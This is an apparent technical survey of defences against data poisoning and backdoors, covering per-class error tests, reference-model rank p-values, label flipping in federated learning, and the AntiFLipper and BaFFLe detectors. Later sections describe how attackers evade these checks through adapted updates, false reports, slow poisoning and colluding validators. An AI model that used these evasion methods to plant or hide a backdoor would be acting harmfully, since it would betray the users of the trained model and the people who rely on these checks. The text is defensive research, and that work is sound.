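A z-test flags more honest pairs when the test set is bigger. If recall is 80% and $\tau$ is 1 point, a test at the 5% level would flag 12% of honest pairs with 1,000 images per model. With 40,000 images it would flag 70%, because the two networks really do differ and the test has enough data to detect the difference.

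The size of $\tau$ in practice is less clear than the most striking examples suggest. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 sixteen times with the same settings, software, hardware and random seeds, so the runs differed only in execution details such as the order in which parallel calculations finished. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, but accuracy on camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. The camel figures match 8 and 19 correct out of 21, so they probably come from a very small sample, since the 100 camels in the standard test set would give whole percentages. They are also the extremes of 16 runs in the most variable of 100 classes, so chance in the choice of images may explain much of the gap.

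*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that, over ten honest runs, the standard deviation of accuracy on a single class was up to 4 times that of overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, and up to 23 times on CIFAR-100. Some of this difference is expected because each class contains only a fraction of the images. If images switched between right and wrong independently, a class with a tenth of the images would have about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times the overall standard deviation, and a class with a hundredth would have 10 times. The CIFAR-10 figure is close to this prediction. The CIFAR-100 figure is more than double the prediction, but it is the largest of 100 estimates that each rest on ten runs.

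The best evidence on the other side comes from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, for which Jordan (2023) trained one CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times. After 64 passes through the training data, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points between runs, close to the 0.145 expected if individual images switched between right and wrong independently. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of new images, so almost all of the apparent difference between runs came from the particular images in the test set. McNemar's test handles such differences well because it assumes that each image only one of the two networks gets right is a separate coin toss.

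Jordan found exceptions. The true standard deviation was 0.52 points after only 4 training passes and 2.08 points for a large language model that Jordan adapted to a small task. For networks trained on photographs, it was several times higher on sketches than on ordinary photographs. Jordan's estimates are also for overall accuracy, which could stay the same even if the boundary between cats and dogs shifted from run to run, raising recall for one and lowering it for the other. Only five pairs of test images had errors that departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points, but much weaker dependence would be enough to make recall vary. If the errors on one class's images had an average covariance of just 0.0001, that class's recall would vary by roughly 1 extra point between runs.

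So sampling error alone can be a nearly adequate estimate of the noise for a stable, fully trained network on familiar data, but it can be far too low in other cases. Tolpegin and colleagues saw a standard deviation of up to 1.45 points in the recall of an attacked class over ten runs. If runs without an attack vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 2.05 points. The 6.28-point fall for airplanes is then 3.1 standard deviations instead of 3.5, and the corrected p-value is about 0.02 instead of 0.005.

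### Ranking the suspect among clean models

A better approach is to measure honest variation directly. The inspector trains $m$ clean reference models, with different random seeds but otherwise as much like the suspect as possible, and computes the same statistic for all of them on the same test images. This could be the error rate on speed-limit signs. If $b$ of the reference models have a value at least as extreme as the suspect's, then

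$$p=\frac{1+b}{m+1}$$

If the suspect model is also clean, it is one more model of the same kind as the reference models. It is then equally likely to have any of the $m+1$ ranks, so the probability that it has one of the $b+1$ most extreme is $(b+1)/(m+1)$. The test uses the spread of the reference models as the null distribution, so it needs no normal approximation. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses the same formula to assess computer-generated designs such as molecules, states the required condition as exchangeability, which means that changing the order of the models must not change the probabilities.

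*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that leaving out the 1s and using $b/m$, the share of reference models that are as extreme, produces too many false alarms. With 20 reference models and a 5% threshold, the true false-alarm rate would be 2 in 21, or 9.5%. It can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which remains significant after any correction for multiple tests.

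The correct formula can't give a p-value below $1/(m+1)$, so 19 reference models are just enough for one test at the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction, the inspector would need 199 for ten classes and 1,999 for 100 classes. An option that needs fewer models is to reduce each model to one number, such as its largest deviation from the average in any class, measured in standard deviations, and rank the models by that number. Nineteen reference models are then enough for any number of classes. The average and standard deviation must come from all 20 models or from a separate set. If they came from the 19 references alone, the suspect would look more unusual than it is, because it would be the only model left out of the calculation.

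Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, used a ranking of this kind to detect backdoors, though they didn't rank per-class errors. They added random noise to an image from each class, averaged the resulting labels, and took the share of the most common one, which tends to be higher when a backdoor has enlarged the target class's region. For one family of triggers, they caught 98% of backdoored networks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 6% of clean ones. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, the figures were 72% and 10%.

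Xiang, Xiong and Li also show how hard it is to get suitable references. They note that a customer who already had good clean models for the task wouldn't need the suspect one, so they trained a small number of "shadow" models, with the same design as the suspect, on the customer's few clean images. These models had less training data than the suspect, and their values were so scattered that the researchers added an option to treat the highest values, up to a fifth of the total, as outliers. This catches more backdoors but weakens the guarantee. With 50 shadow models, treating 10 values as outliers raises the average of their bound on the false-alarm rate from 6% to 25%. Poorly trained references would be a serious problem for comparing per-class errors, because they would make more mistakes than the suspect in nearly every class and could hide a real increase. References trained on the supplier's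 poisoned data would be no better, since they would have the backdoor too.

An inspector who checks many suspect models against one set of reference models should also expect correlated mistakes. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, prove that the resulting p-values are positively dependent, so an unlucky set of references can affect the result for every suspect. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) ranks single training examples instead of whole models, and it reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the example is poisoned. This limits how often the test misses poisoned examples, rather than how often it flags clean ones. Doing the same for models would require reference models with the right kind of backdoor, which an inspector is unlikely to have.

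With only a few training runs, a cruder rule is better than none. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), a study of eye photographs, counted an improvement only if it exceeded the usual variation between seeds and was positive for all three seeds. Neither of its two new ways of combining models passed. Three reference models can't give a rank p-value below 0.25, so such a rule can screen out weak claims but can't establish that a model is abnormal. Other backdoor detectors measure unusualness differently. BaFFLe uses the local outlier factor, the object-detection method of Wang, Zhao and colleagues uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and *Neural Cleanse* uses the median absolute deviation, which some successors replaced with p-values based on order statistics.

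### What a significant result means

Even with a large test set, a proper correction and good references, a small p-value means only that the suspect differs from the reference models in that class. The cause could be a backdoor, but it could also be a supplier who used fewer photographs of that class, labelled them carelessly or trained for less time. The reference-model test rules out random seeds as the cause, but not differences in data or settings that the references don't share. In the airplane example, the p-value is 0.0005 and an attacker did tamper with the training data, but the model has no backdoor because there is no trigger.

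## Label flipping in federated learning: damage confined to two classes

The airplane figures come from an experiment in federated learning, in which the participants keep their data to themselves. A server sends the current model to some of the participants, or clients, which might be phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model briefly on its own examples and returns the changed weights. The server averages them and starts the next round with the result. If $k$ clients take part in round $r$ and client $i$ returns the weights $\theta_{r,i}$, the new model is

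$$\theta_r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_{r,i}$$

Many federated learning systems give clients with more examples more weight when averaging their model updates. The server never sees the examples, so it can't check their labels. An attacker who controls a client can relabel its airplane images as birds and otherwise follow the training procedure exactly.

Tolpegin and colleagues divided the training images evenly and at random among 50 clients, and the server picked 5 of them in each of 200 rounds. Five of the 50 clients were malicious and relabelled all their source-class images as the target class. The researchers chose three pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and three from Fashion-MNIST, ranging from pairs that a model trained without the attack rarely confused to pairs that it often confused. The table shows how many of the 1,000 source-class test images the model labelled as the target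 class without the attack, and how much the attack changed recall, in percentage points averaged over ten runs.

| Source → target | Honest confusions | Source recall | Target recall | All other classes, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 16 | −6.28 | +1.58 | +0.34 |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | −6.22 | +2.28 | +0.16 |
| Dog → cat | 200 | −6.12 | +3.00 | +0.17 |
| Trouser → dress | 18 | −2.23 | +0.25 | +0.01 |
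| Coat → shirt | 51 | −9.96 | +2.40 | +0.09 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | −8.87 | +2.59 | +0.20 |

Overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than half a point in all three attacks, but one class lost about six points, a drop just large enough to distinguish from chance on 1,000 test images. The last column adds up eight classes, so its small totals could hide a loss in one class that was offset by a gain in another.

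Recall rose for the target class, whereas in *BadNets* it fell for speed-limit signs. This is probably because flipping makes the model apply the label "bird" more often, including to real birds that it used to misclassify as airplanes. The effect is clearer with heavier poisoning. When 40% of the clients relabelled dogs as cats, recall for dogs fell from about 69% to zero, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. The drop in recall for dogs would by itself have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, so the other classes must have gained about 30 points of recall between them. Most of that gain was probably for cats, since a model that never uses the label "dog" can't misclassify cats as dogs.

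### Why the other classes escape

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, trace the effect to the last layer of the network, where each class has its own set of weights. For one training image, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the score of class $i$ is

$$\delta_i=p_i-y_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to $\delta_i$. An honest client with a picture of an airplane therefore raises the airplane score and lowers the bird score, and a malicious client does the reverse. On pictures of frogs or ships the two clients agree.

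Jebreel and colleagues trained one client's model twice from the same starting point, first with honest labels and then with cats relabelled as dogs. Over all 11 million weights, the two updates differed in direction by only 0.41 degrees. The angle was 115 degrees for the last-layer weights of the two attacked classes, so these parts of the updates partly cancelled each other. It was 18 degrees for the last-layer weights of the other eight classes. A server that compares whole updates could easily miss the attack because the updates differ substantially in only a small fraction of the weights.

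Tolpegin and colleagues also based their defence on the last layer. They collected each client's changes to the weights of the suspected source class, reduced them to two dimensions and plotted them. The malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster, even with only one malicious client among the 50. However, they used evenly divided data and showed only plots, without reporting how many attackers were caught or honest clients wrongly accused.

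### Timing and the choice of classes

When Tolpegin and colleagues stopped the poisoning at round 75, recall for the source class quickly recovered, and the final models were about as good as unpoisoned ones. When they started it at round 75, recall varied from round to round with the number of malicious clients the server happened to pick. Picking three or four more than in the previous round could lower recall by 40 points or more.

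Final recall therefore depended heavily on whether a malicious client took part in the last round. For airplanes, it averaged 73.90% if at least one did and 82.45% if none did. For dogs the figures were 57.50% and 73.10%, and for coats 51.50% and 89.60%. With 5 malicious clients among 50 and 5 clients chosen for each round, at least one malicious client takes part about 42% of the time. An average fall of six points could thus combine some models that lost ten points or more with others that lost almost nothing. However, the published spread between runs is at most 1.45 points, which is too small for such a mixture, so the averages in the table may cover more than the final round. An inspector who checks only the finished model might miss an attack that did serious damage a few rounds earlier, which is one reason to compare per-class errors after every round, as BaFFLe does.

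Label flipping often did more harm to pairs of classes that models confused less often without an attack. A model trained without malicious clients mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds. Yet in four of six comparisons, each with a different share of malicious clients, relabelling airplanes as birds lowered the source class's recall more than relabelling dogs as cats did. On the clothing pictures, relabelling coats as shirts generally did more harm than relabelling shirts as T-shirts, although models trained without malicious clients made the second mistake more than twice as often.

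Airplanes lost more recall than dogs partly because they had more to lose. With 40% of clients malicious, recall fell by 73 points for airplanes and by 69 points, to zero, for dogs. With 10% malicious, the losses in the table above are practically equal. The results are good evidence that how often a model normally confuses two classes is a poor guide to how vulnerable the pair is, but weaker evidence that rarely confused pairs are more vulnerable. A defender would be unwise to watch only the pairs that the model already mixes up.

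### How much poisoned data it takes

The share of malicious clients can also be a misleading guide to the damage. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, trained a model to recognise simple sketches, using ten clients that held different amounts of each class. Training updated only the last layer, and malicious clients relabelled circles as donuts. With three malicious clients, the model labelled 12.6% of clean circles as donuts after 50 rounds. With five, it labelled 0.6%, the same as with no attack. The three happened to hold 64% of all the circles in the training data, and the five held 21%.

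When all ten clients were malicious, the model labelled 97.8% of circles as donuts and overall accuracy fell by 9.70 points. Circles made up a tenth of the test images, so these errors account for almost all of the fall. This result, from a different task and a different kind of training, supports the finding that the damage stays in the attacked classes.

It's a little surprising that relabelling a fifth of the circles had no effect, when relabelling a tenth of the airplanes caused a six-point drop. One likely explanation is that all ten clients took part in every round, so correctly labelled circles always outnumbered mislabelled ones. In the airplane experiment the server picked five clients at a time, so two malicious clients could easily make up 40% of a round. Training only the last layer may also have made the sketch recogniser less sensitive to the false labels.

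Real attackers may control far fewer clients than any of these experiments assume. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that research on poisoning assumes unrealistic shares of compromised clients. They studied attacks meant to degrade a whole model, but the criticism also applies to label flipping between two classes. Compromising 10% of clients is much harder among millions of phones than in a consortium of ten hospitals, where one hospital is enough.

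### Honest clients that look like attackers

The server could leave out clients with false labels if it could identify them, but it can't do so reliably from the model's accuracy on each client's data. A model trained mostly on correct labels should score badly on a client whose labels are false, but it also scores badly on an honest client that holds mostly difficult classes.

Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, show why it matters whether a client is missing classes or has wrong labels. In one experiment, 10 of 100 clients had correctly labelled images from only two, four or seven of the ten classes, and excluding those clients made the final model less accurate. In another, 80 of the 100 had mislabelled images, and excluding them made the model more accurate. The researchers then scored each client by testing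 its trained model on the server's own data. The score fell for both kinds of client, and the researchers concede that it can't be used to tell them apart.

Defences that look for unusual updates have the same difficulty. *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested four on MNIST with 20 clients, five of which relabelled 5s as 8s. With evenly divided data, all four kept recall for the digit 5 between 53% and 60%, compared with 60% for plain averaging without an attack. With very uneven data, where each group of clients held mostly its own few digits, recall for 5 was between 0% and 2%. Recall for 9, which the attack did not involve, was 0% under three of the four.

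A server that discards unusual updates can easily discard the only clients with many 9s. An inspector who saw those per-class figures could reasonably but wrongly suspect an attack on 9s. Li and colleagues didn't test these defences on uneven data without attackers, so it is unclear how much of the damage the defences alone would have caused.

Their own method makes more use of per-class accuracy. The server tests each client's model on a clean, labelled dataset and scores it by a weighted sum of its per-class recalls, where each class's weight is 1 minus the global model's recall for that class. In their invented example, two clients both have an average recall of about 73% over three classes. The first has recalls of 71%, 82% and 65%, and the second has 41%, 80% and 97%. The global model's recalls are 24%, 55% and 57%, so the weights are 0.76, 0.45 and 0.43. The first client scores 1.19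 and the second 1.09, so the server ranks the first higher, because it does better on the class where the global model's recall is lowest.

On the most uneven MNIST data, this method reached 88% overall accuracy, and the best of the other four reached 72%. But the method needs clean data that many servers don't have and an estimate of how many clients are malicious. It also treats low recall as a sign of attack, although the digit 5 had only 60% recall with no attacker.

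*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that simply averaging all clients' gradients can give a smaller error than the usual defences if clients' data differ enough. If a share $\rho$ of the clients have false labels, and each of their gradients differs from the honest average by at most $A$, then the average over all clients is within $\rho A$ of the honest average. False labels alone can change a gradient by only a limited amount, so $A$ is bounded, whereas an attacker who can send any numbers could make it enormous. Defences designed for that stronger attacker discard useful information from unusual but honest clients.

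### Adjusting accuracy for the mix of labels

Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, first tried to find attackers by comparing each client's accuracy with the average. Their December 2026 revision instead compares each client's accuracy with the accuracy an honest client with the same mix of labels should have.

Each client tests the current global model on its own data and reports, for every label, how many images it has and how many the model gets right. Let $\pi_{jk}$ be the share of client $j$'s images with label $k$, and let $A_k$ be the model's recall for class $k$. If that recall is the same on every client's images, an honest client's accuracy $a_j$ has the expected value

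$$\mathbb{E}[a_j]=\sum_k \pi_{jk}A_k$$

Let $\bar\pi_k$ be the share of label $k$ among all clients' images. The expected gap between the client and the average is then $\sum_k(\pi_{jk}-\bar\pi_k)A_k$. It is negative for anyone with more than their share of hard classes, so a comparison with the average penalises them for their photographs. The class-conditional residual removes this gap by subtracting the expected accuracy:

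$$r_j=a_j-\sum_k\pi_{jk}\hat A_k$$

Here $\hat A_k$ is the server's estimate of the recall, which it gets by pooling the clients' reports. For an honest client, the residual should be close to zero whatever its mix of labels. Now suppose that an attacker relabels every image of each class $k$ as some other class $\sigma(k)$. The model agrees with the false label only when it makes that particular mistake, which happens at a rate $C_{k\sigma(k)}$. With $\pi_{jk}$ now standing for the true classes of the attacker's images, the expected residual is

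$$\mathbb{E}[r_j]=\sum_k\pi_{jk}C_{k\sigma(k)}-\sum_k\pi_{jk}A_{\sigma(k)}$$

A hypothetical model has 50% recall for cats and 90% for both automobiles and trucks. If the three classes are equally common, its accuracy is about 77%. An honest client has 170 cats and 30 trucks. The model gets 85 of the cats and 27 of the trucks right, so the client reports an accuracy of 112 out of 200, or 56%.

An attacker has 120 automobiles and 80 trucks and relabels the trucks as automobiles. The model classifies 108 of the automobiles correctly. It also mistakes 5% of the trucks for automobiles, and these 4 answers match the false labels. The attacker therefore also reports that 112 of 200 answers match its labels.

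Both clients are 21 points below average, so raw accuracy can't separate them. The honest client's expected accuracy is $0.85\times50\%+0.15\times90\%=56\%$, so its residual is zero. All the attacker's images are labeled "automobile", for which the expected accuracy is 90%, so the attacker's residual is −34 points.

AntiFLipper uses the residuals to raise or lower its trust in each client. A second check compares each client's change to the last layer with the median change, because false labels push those weights the wrong way. The server excludes clients that repeatedly fail, but always keeps at least 60% of all clients. It then averages the remaining updates in proportion to trust. The method took about as much server time as plain averaging and added 6.8% to the clients' training time.

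### How well the residual works

Rahman and colleagues tested AntiFLipper on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, eight of them attackers that relabelled all their images. With moderately uneven data, it reached 72.0% accuracy over three runs, compared with 69.2% for the best of six other methods and 44.2% for plain averaging. It found every attacker and excluded no honest client. A version that used raw accuracy instead of the residual also found every attacker and reached 71.0%, so this wasn't a hard test of the residual.

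The residual made a much bigger difference with severely uneven data, where a few clients held most of each class. The figures below are averages of three runs.

| | Plain averaging | Raw accuracy | AntiFLipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers: honest clients excluded | – | 18.3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| No attackers: model accuracy | 57.6% | 16.3% | 54.3% |
| 40% attackers: attackers found | – | 88% | 96% |
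| 40% attackers: honest clients excluded | – | 94% | 0% |
| 40% attackers: model accuracy | 43.8% | 13.0% | 49.1% |

Raw accuracy probably did so badly because some client is always below average. Each time the server excludes the lowest client, the average of the rest goes up, and other honest clients fall below it. Limiting the number of exclusions reduced the harm, but the server still excluded 8 of the 20.

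With no attackers, AntiFLipper was about three points less accurate than plain averaging. It excluded nobody, so any real loss must come from the unequal weights it gave to clients. However, accuracy had a standard deviation of nearly 10 points between runs, and three runs are too few to measure a three-point difference well. The residual without the last-layer check was more accurate, at 60.2%, so the last-layer check may cause the loss. Under a weak attack, in which attackers with moderately uneven data relabelled only a quarter of their images, AntiFLipper found every attacker but was less accurate than plain averaging (72.1% against 73.6%), because most of the excluded clients' labels were correct.

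These attackers were easier to find than Tolpegin's would be. With ten equally common classes, a client that relabels its airplanes as birds and changes nothing else has false labels on a tenth of its images. If recall for birds is 70% and the model mistakes 2% of airplanes for birds, the expected residual is −6.8 points, compared with roughly −68 if the client relabelled everything with similar recalls. Chance alone would move the accuracy of a client with 2,500 images by about 0.9 points, so the smaller residual should still be detectable with enough images, but the recall estimates would need to be much more accurate.

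Those estimates are weakest when one attacker holds most of a class, because the defence is then comparing the attacker largely with itself. If the attacker in the invented example supplied 90% of all images labelled "automobile", and the server trusted all clients equally, the attacker's own reports would lower the estimated recall to about 59%. Its residual would then shrink from −34 points to −3.

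Attackers can also send false reports by training on false labels but testing the model on the original ones. If the global model hasn't yet learned from the false labels, such a report looks exactly like an honest one, so no test that uses only reports can do better than chance. With moderately uneven data, the residual alone caught 62% of these attackers, because the model had by then trained on some of their false labels, and the last-layer check caught the rest. With severely uneven data, Rahman and colleagues caught only 1 of 24 such attackers, and accuracy was 43.1%, no better than plain averaging. They call this the main open problem, since the adjustment that protects honest clients with unusual data also hides the attackers.

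The method doesn't cover backdoors and would probably do poorly on them. An attacker's clean images keep their correct labels, so they produce no deficit. The model's predictions for triggered images differ from their labels at first, but as it learns to give them the target label, they start to count as correct too. A successful backdoor therefore removes the evidence that the residual depends on. A backdoor can also have little effect on clean accuracy. In a separate attack by Perifanis and Pavlidis, half of the clients added a trigger to a fifth of their sketches and relabelled those sketches as donuts. The final model labelled 31% of triggered sketches from other classes as donuts, and its accuracy on clean sketches was only 0.54 points lower.

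## BaFFLe: comparing per-class errors from one training round to the next

AntiFLipper requires access to each client's weights, which many federated systems deliberately prevent because weights can reveal the examples used to train them. These systems use secure aggregation, a protocol that gives the server the average of the clients' updates without revealing any single update. Andreina and colleagues designed BaFFLe to work under that restriction. It compares the per-class errors of each new averaged model with those of the models from earlier rounds.

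BaFFLe's premise is that a new backdoor shifts per-class errors more than a round of honest training does. If that holds once a model has stabilized, models from earlier rounds can serve as references with the same design and almost the same training.

### Scoring one round

The server sends the new model and the most recent accepted models to a few clients, which test them all on their own labelled data. Let $f$ be the last accepted model and $f'$ the new one. Write $s_y$ for the source-focused error of class $y$ and $t_y$ for its target-focused error. For every class, the client computes

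$$v^s_y=s_y(f)-s_y(f'),\qquad v^t_y=t_y(f)-t_y(f')$$

A positive value means fewer errors than before. With $K$ classes there are $2K$ of these changes, and the client treats them as the coordinates of a point. Each earlier round in the window gives another point. The points from honest rounds should form a cluster, and the point from a poisoned round should fall outside it.

To decide what counts as outside, BaFFLe uses the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. A fixed distance would be a poor threshold, because the changes between rounds shrink as training goes on. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, set out the calculation step by step. Let $d(p,o)$ be the distance between points $p$ and $o$, and let $d_k(o)$ be the distance from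 $o$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from $p$ to $o$ is

$$\text{reach}_k(p,o)=\max\{d_k(o),\,d(p,o)\}$$

This is the ordinary distance, except that it never falls below $d_k(o)$, so accidental near-coincidences inside a cluster don't distort the result. The local density of $p$ is the inverse of its average reachability distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours, the set $N_k(p)$:

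$$\text{lrd}_k(p)=\left(\frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)}\text{reach}_k(p,o)\right)^{-1}$$

The local outlier factor is the average density of those neighbours divided by the density of $p$ itself:

$$\text{LOF}_k(p)=\frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)}\frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(p)}$$

A score near 1 means the point is about as densely packed as its neighbours, and a score of 3 means the neighbours are three times as densely packed as the point.

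Here is an invented example with the three road-sign classes and a window of four rounds. The entries are image counts instead of shares, which doesn't change the score because it is a ratio.

| Round | Stop missed | Speed limit missed | Warning missed | Wrongly "stop" | Wrongly "speed limit" | Wrongly "warning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
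| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New, poisoned | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| New, honest | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In round 2, for instance, the model stopped mislabelling one stop sign as a speed limit. The points for the four past rounds form a square with sides of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. With $k=2$, each point's two nearest neighbours are at that distance, so each point has a density of $1/1.41$ and a score of exactly 1.

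In the poisoned round, the model mislabels six more stop signs as speed-limit signs. The round's nearest neighbours are rounds 1 and 3, at distances of $\sqrt{72}\approx8.49$ and $\sqrt{74}\approx8.60$. These average 8.54, so the score is $8.54/1.41\approx6.0$. In the honest round, the model mislabels one more speed-limit sign as a stop sign. That round's nearest neighbours are rounds 1 and 2, at distances of 1.41 and 2. These average 1.71, so the score is $1.71/1.41\approx1.2$.

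BaFFLe sets $k$ to half the window. The client objects if the new score is higher than the average score of the last few accepted rounds (five for a window of 20). This is a low threshold, because ordinary rounds often score above the average of other ordinary rounds. With a threshold of 1, the client in the example would object to both the honest round and the poisoned one.

The score also gets less sensitive as the number of classes grows, because it adds up the noise in all $2K$ coordinates. If honest changes vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, two honest rounds are typically about $2\sigma\sqrt K$ apart. An attack that shifts two coordinates by $\delta$ each lies about $\sqrt{4K\sigma^2+2\delta^2}$ from the honest rounds. For this distance to be twice the distance between honest rounds, $\delta$ must be $\sigma\sqrt{6K}$, which is 7.7 standard deviations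 with 10 classes and 24.5 with 100. Bowker's test has the same weakness when an attack affects only one pair of classes.

Voting makes the low threshold workable. The server has ten randomly chosen clients vote on the new model and goes back to the previous one if enough of them object, usually five or more. If each client independently objected to 15% of honest rounds, five or more would object to the same round only about 1% of the time.

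### What the experiments found

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on FEMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters, with 3,550. Ten clients trained in each round, and the data were split moderately unevenly among clients. On CIFAR-10 the attacker wanted the model to classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. Striped backgrounds occur in ordinary photographs, so the attacker doesn't have to add a trigger to the image. On FEMNIST the attacker relabelled one whole class as another.

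In both cases a single malicious client used model replacement, an attack devised by Bagdasaryan and others. The client trains a backdoored model and scales up its update so that the averaged model is close to the backdoored one. If the server averages ten updates equally, multiplying the malicious update by ten is roughly enough.

The main tests began with a model that had already trained for 10,000 clean rounds. The table gives the results when five objections were enough to reject a model. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server.

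| Window | CIFAR-10 false alarms, client votes | CIFAR-10 misses, client votes | CIFAR-10 false alarms, server alone | CIFAR-10 misses, server alone | FEMNIST misses, client votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 16.4–19.3% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 rounds | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 11.4–19.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 rounds | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 2.1–16.8% | 0–40% | 0–10% |

With a 20-round window, client votes caught every attack, and false alarms stayed below 5% even when the server added its own vote. A server checking alone rejected between one in nine and one in five honest CIFAR-10 models. Giving the server more data didn't clearly help, since it did worse with 5% of the data than with 1%. The clients' advantage therefore seems to come mostly from combining ten votes.

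The tests were small, since the published rates are consistent with about 10 attacks and 140 honest rounds for each setting with a 20-round window. A detector that catches 10 attacks out of 10 could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Andreina and colleagues also chose the 20-round window because of these results, and the choice mattered a great deal. With 10 rounds, BaFFLe accepted every FEMNIST model, honest or poisoned. They suggest that this window was too short, though it missed at most one attack in ten on CIFAR-10. With 30 rounds, they think, minor outliers among the earlier rounds made new ones look less unusual. A defender without examples of the attack would have trouble finding the right window length.

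The FEMNIST result is weak evidence about backdoors, because the attack was label flipping, which shows up on clean images. All the validating clients noticed it, so it made no difference whether the server required three objections or nine. The CIFAR-10 test was harder, because none of the validating clients had pictures of cars with striped backgrounds, so they could only detect side effects on other images.

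Those side effects may have come from the model replacement rather than the backdoor. Model replacement swaps a model averaged over many clients for one that a single client has just trained on its own uneven data, which could change the per-class errors even if every label were correct. Replacing the model with one from an honest client would show whether BaFFLe rejects that too. Andreina and colleagues don't report such a test, so BaFFLe may partly be detecting the abrupt replacement.

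BaFFLe relies on trustworthy earlier models, but a brief attack early in training may do little harm. In another experiment, the attacker attacked in rounds 100 and 300, and the defence started only after round 500. The early backdoors faded almost at once because the model was still changing quickly, and BaFFLe then caught all but one of the later attacks. BaFFLe might miss a backdoor that lasted through the whole window, because the errors it caused would already be part of the baseline.

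### Attackers who know about the check

An attacker who knows how BaFFLe works can run the same check before sending an update and adjust the update until it passes. But the attacker can use only its own data, which Andreina and colleagues expect to represent the validators' data poorly.

BaFFLe tested adapted attacks, which stayed below the threshold on the attacker's data, on CIFAR-10. Client votes missed one of about nine adapted attacks in one of the three data divisions, and one ordinary attack in another. The server alone missed a third of the adapted attacks in two divisions and none of the ordinary ones. Adapting the attack therefore made no visible difference when there were ten checkers, though it did help against a single one.

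The test supports the argument for an attacker with one client's data. But an attacker who controls several clients, or finds public photographs of the same kind, can predict the validators' errors much better. The validators all had samples of one public dataset, in moderately uneven proportions, so even the single client's data were fairly representative of theirs.

BaFFLe did worse in a later test by *CrowdGuard* (2022), which proposes a rival defence. The attack trained the model to look normal while it learned the backdoor. BaFFLe first had 30 clean rounds on CIFAR-10 to build its history, but it still failed to stop the attack, and the final model gave the attacker's label to 80% of the backdoor images. *CrowdGuard* attributes this to BaFFLe's reliance on the network's final output, the part an attacker has most reason to disguise. However, the model was less mature than the one in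 the original tests. The test may also have included more malicious clients than BaFFLe can tolerate, as did most of the study's other experiments, where nine clients in twenty were malicious.

That limit is lower than an honest majority. Suppose that $m$ of $n$ validating clients are malicious, and that a share $w$ of the honest ones don't notice a poisoned model. If the server needs $q$ objections to reject a model, it must satisfy

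$$m<q\le(1-w)(n-m)$$

The left side prevents the malicious clients from vetoing clean models, and the right side ensures that enough honest clients object to poisoned ones. In the worst of the adapted attacks, only about half the validators objected. With $w=0.5$ and $n=10$, Andreina and colleagues calculate that $m$ must be below 3.33.

Even three malicious clients would be too many on average, because the seven honest ones would produce 3.5 objections and $q$ would have to be at least 4. The formula also makes no allowance for honest clients that object to a clean model by mistake. If the server requires five objections, as in most of the experiments, one malicious validator could be enough to get a poisoned model accepted, since half of the other nine is only 4.5. None of the validators in the experiments lied.

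### Slow poisoning and very uneven data

An attacker can also plant a backdoor gradually. For example, a backdoor that raises one class's error rate by 2 percentage points adds only 0.1 points per round if it is spread evenly over 20 rounds, which is easy to miss among the changes caused by honest training. BaFFLe then adds each accepted model to the history it uses to judge the next one. Also comparing the new model with a much older one might reveal the total change, but honest training changes a model over long periods too.

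Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this. They compared BaFFLe with their own method on three image datasets and two text datasets, and let the attackers poison every round instead of just one. With 40% of the clients malicious, BaFFLe reduced the attack success rate by about 25 points compared with plain averaging, but the rate still averaged above 45%. The attackers didn't try to keep each step small, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

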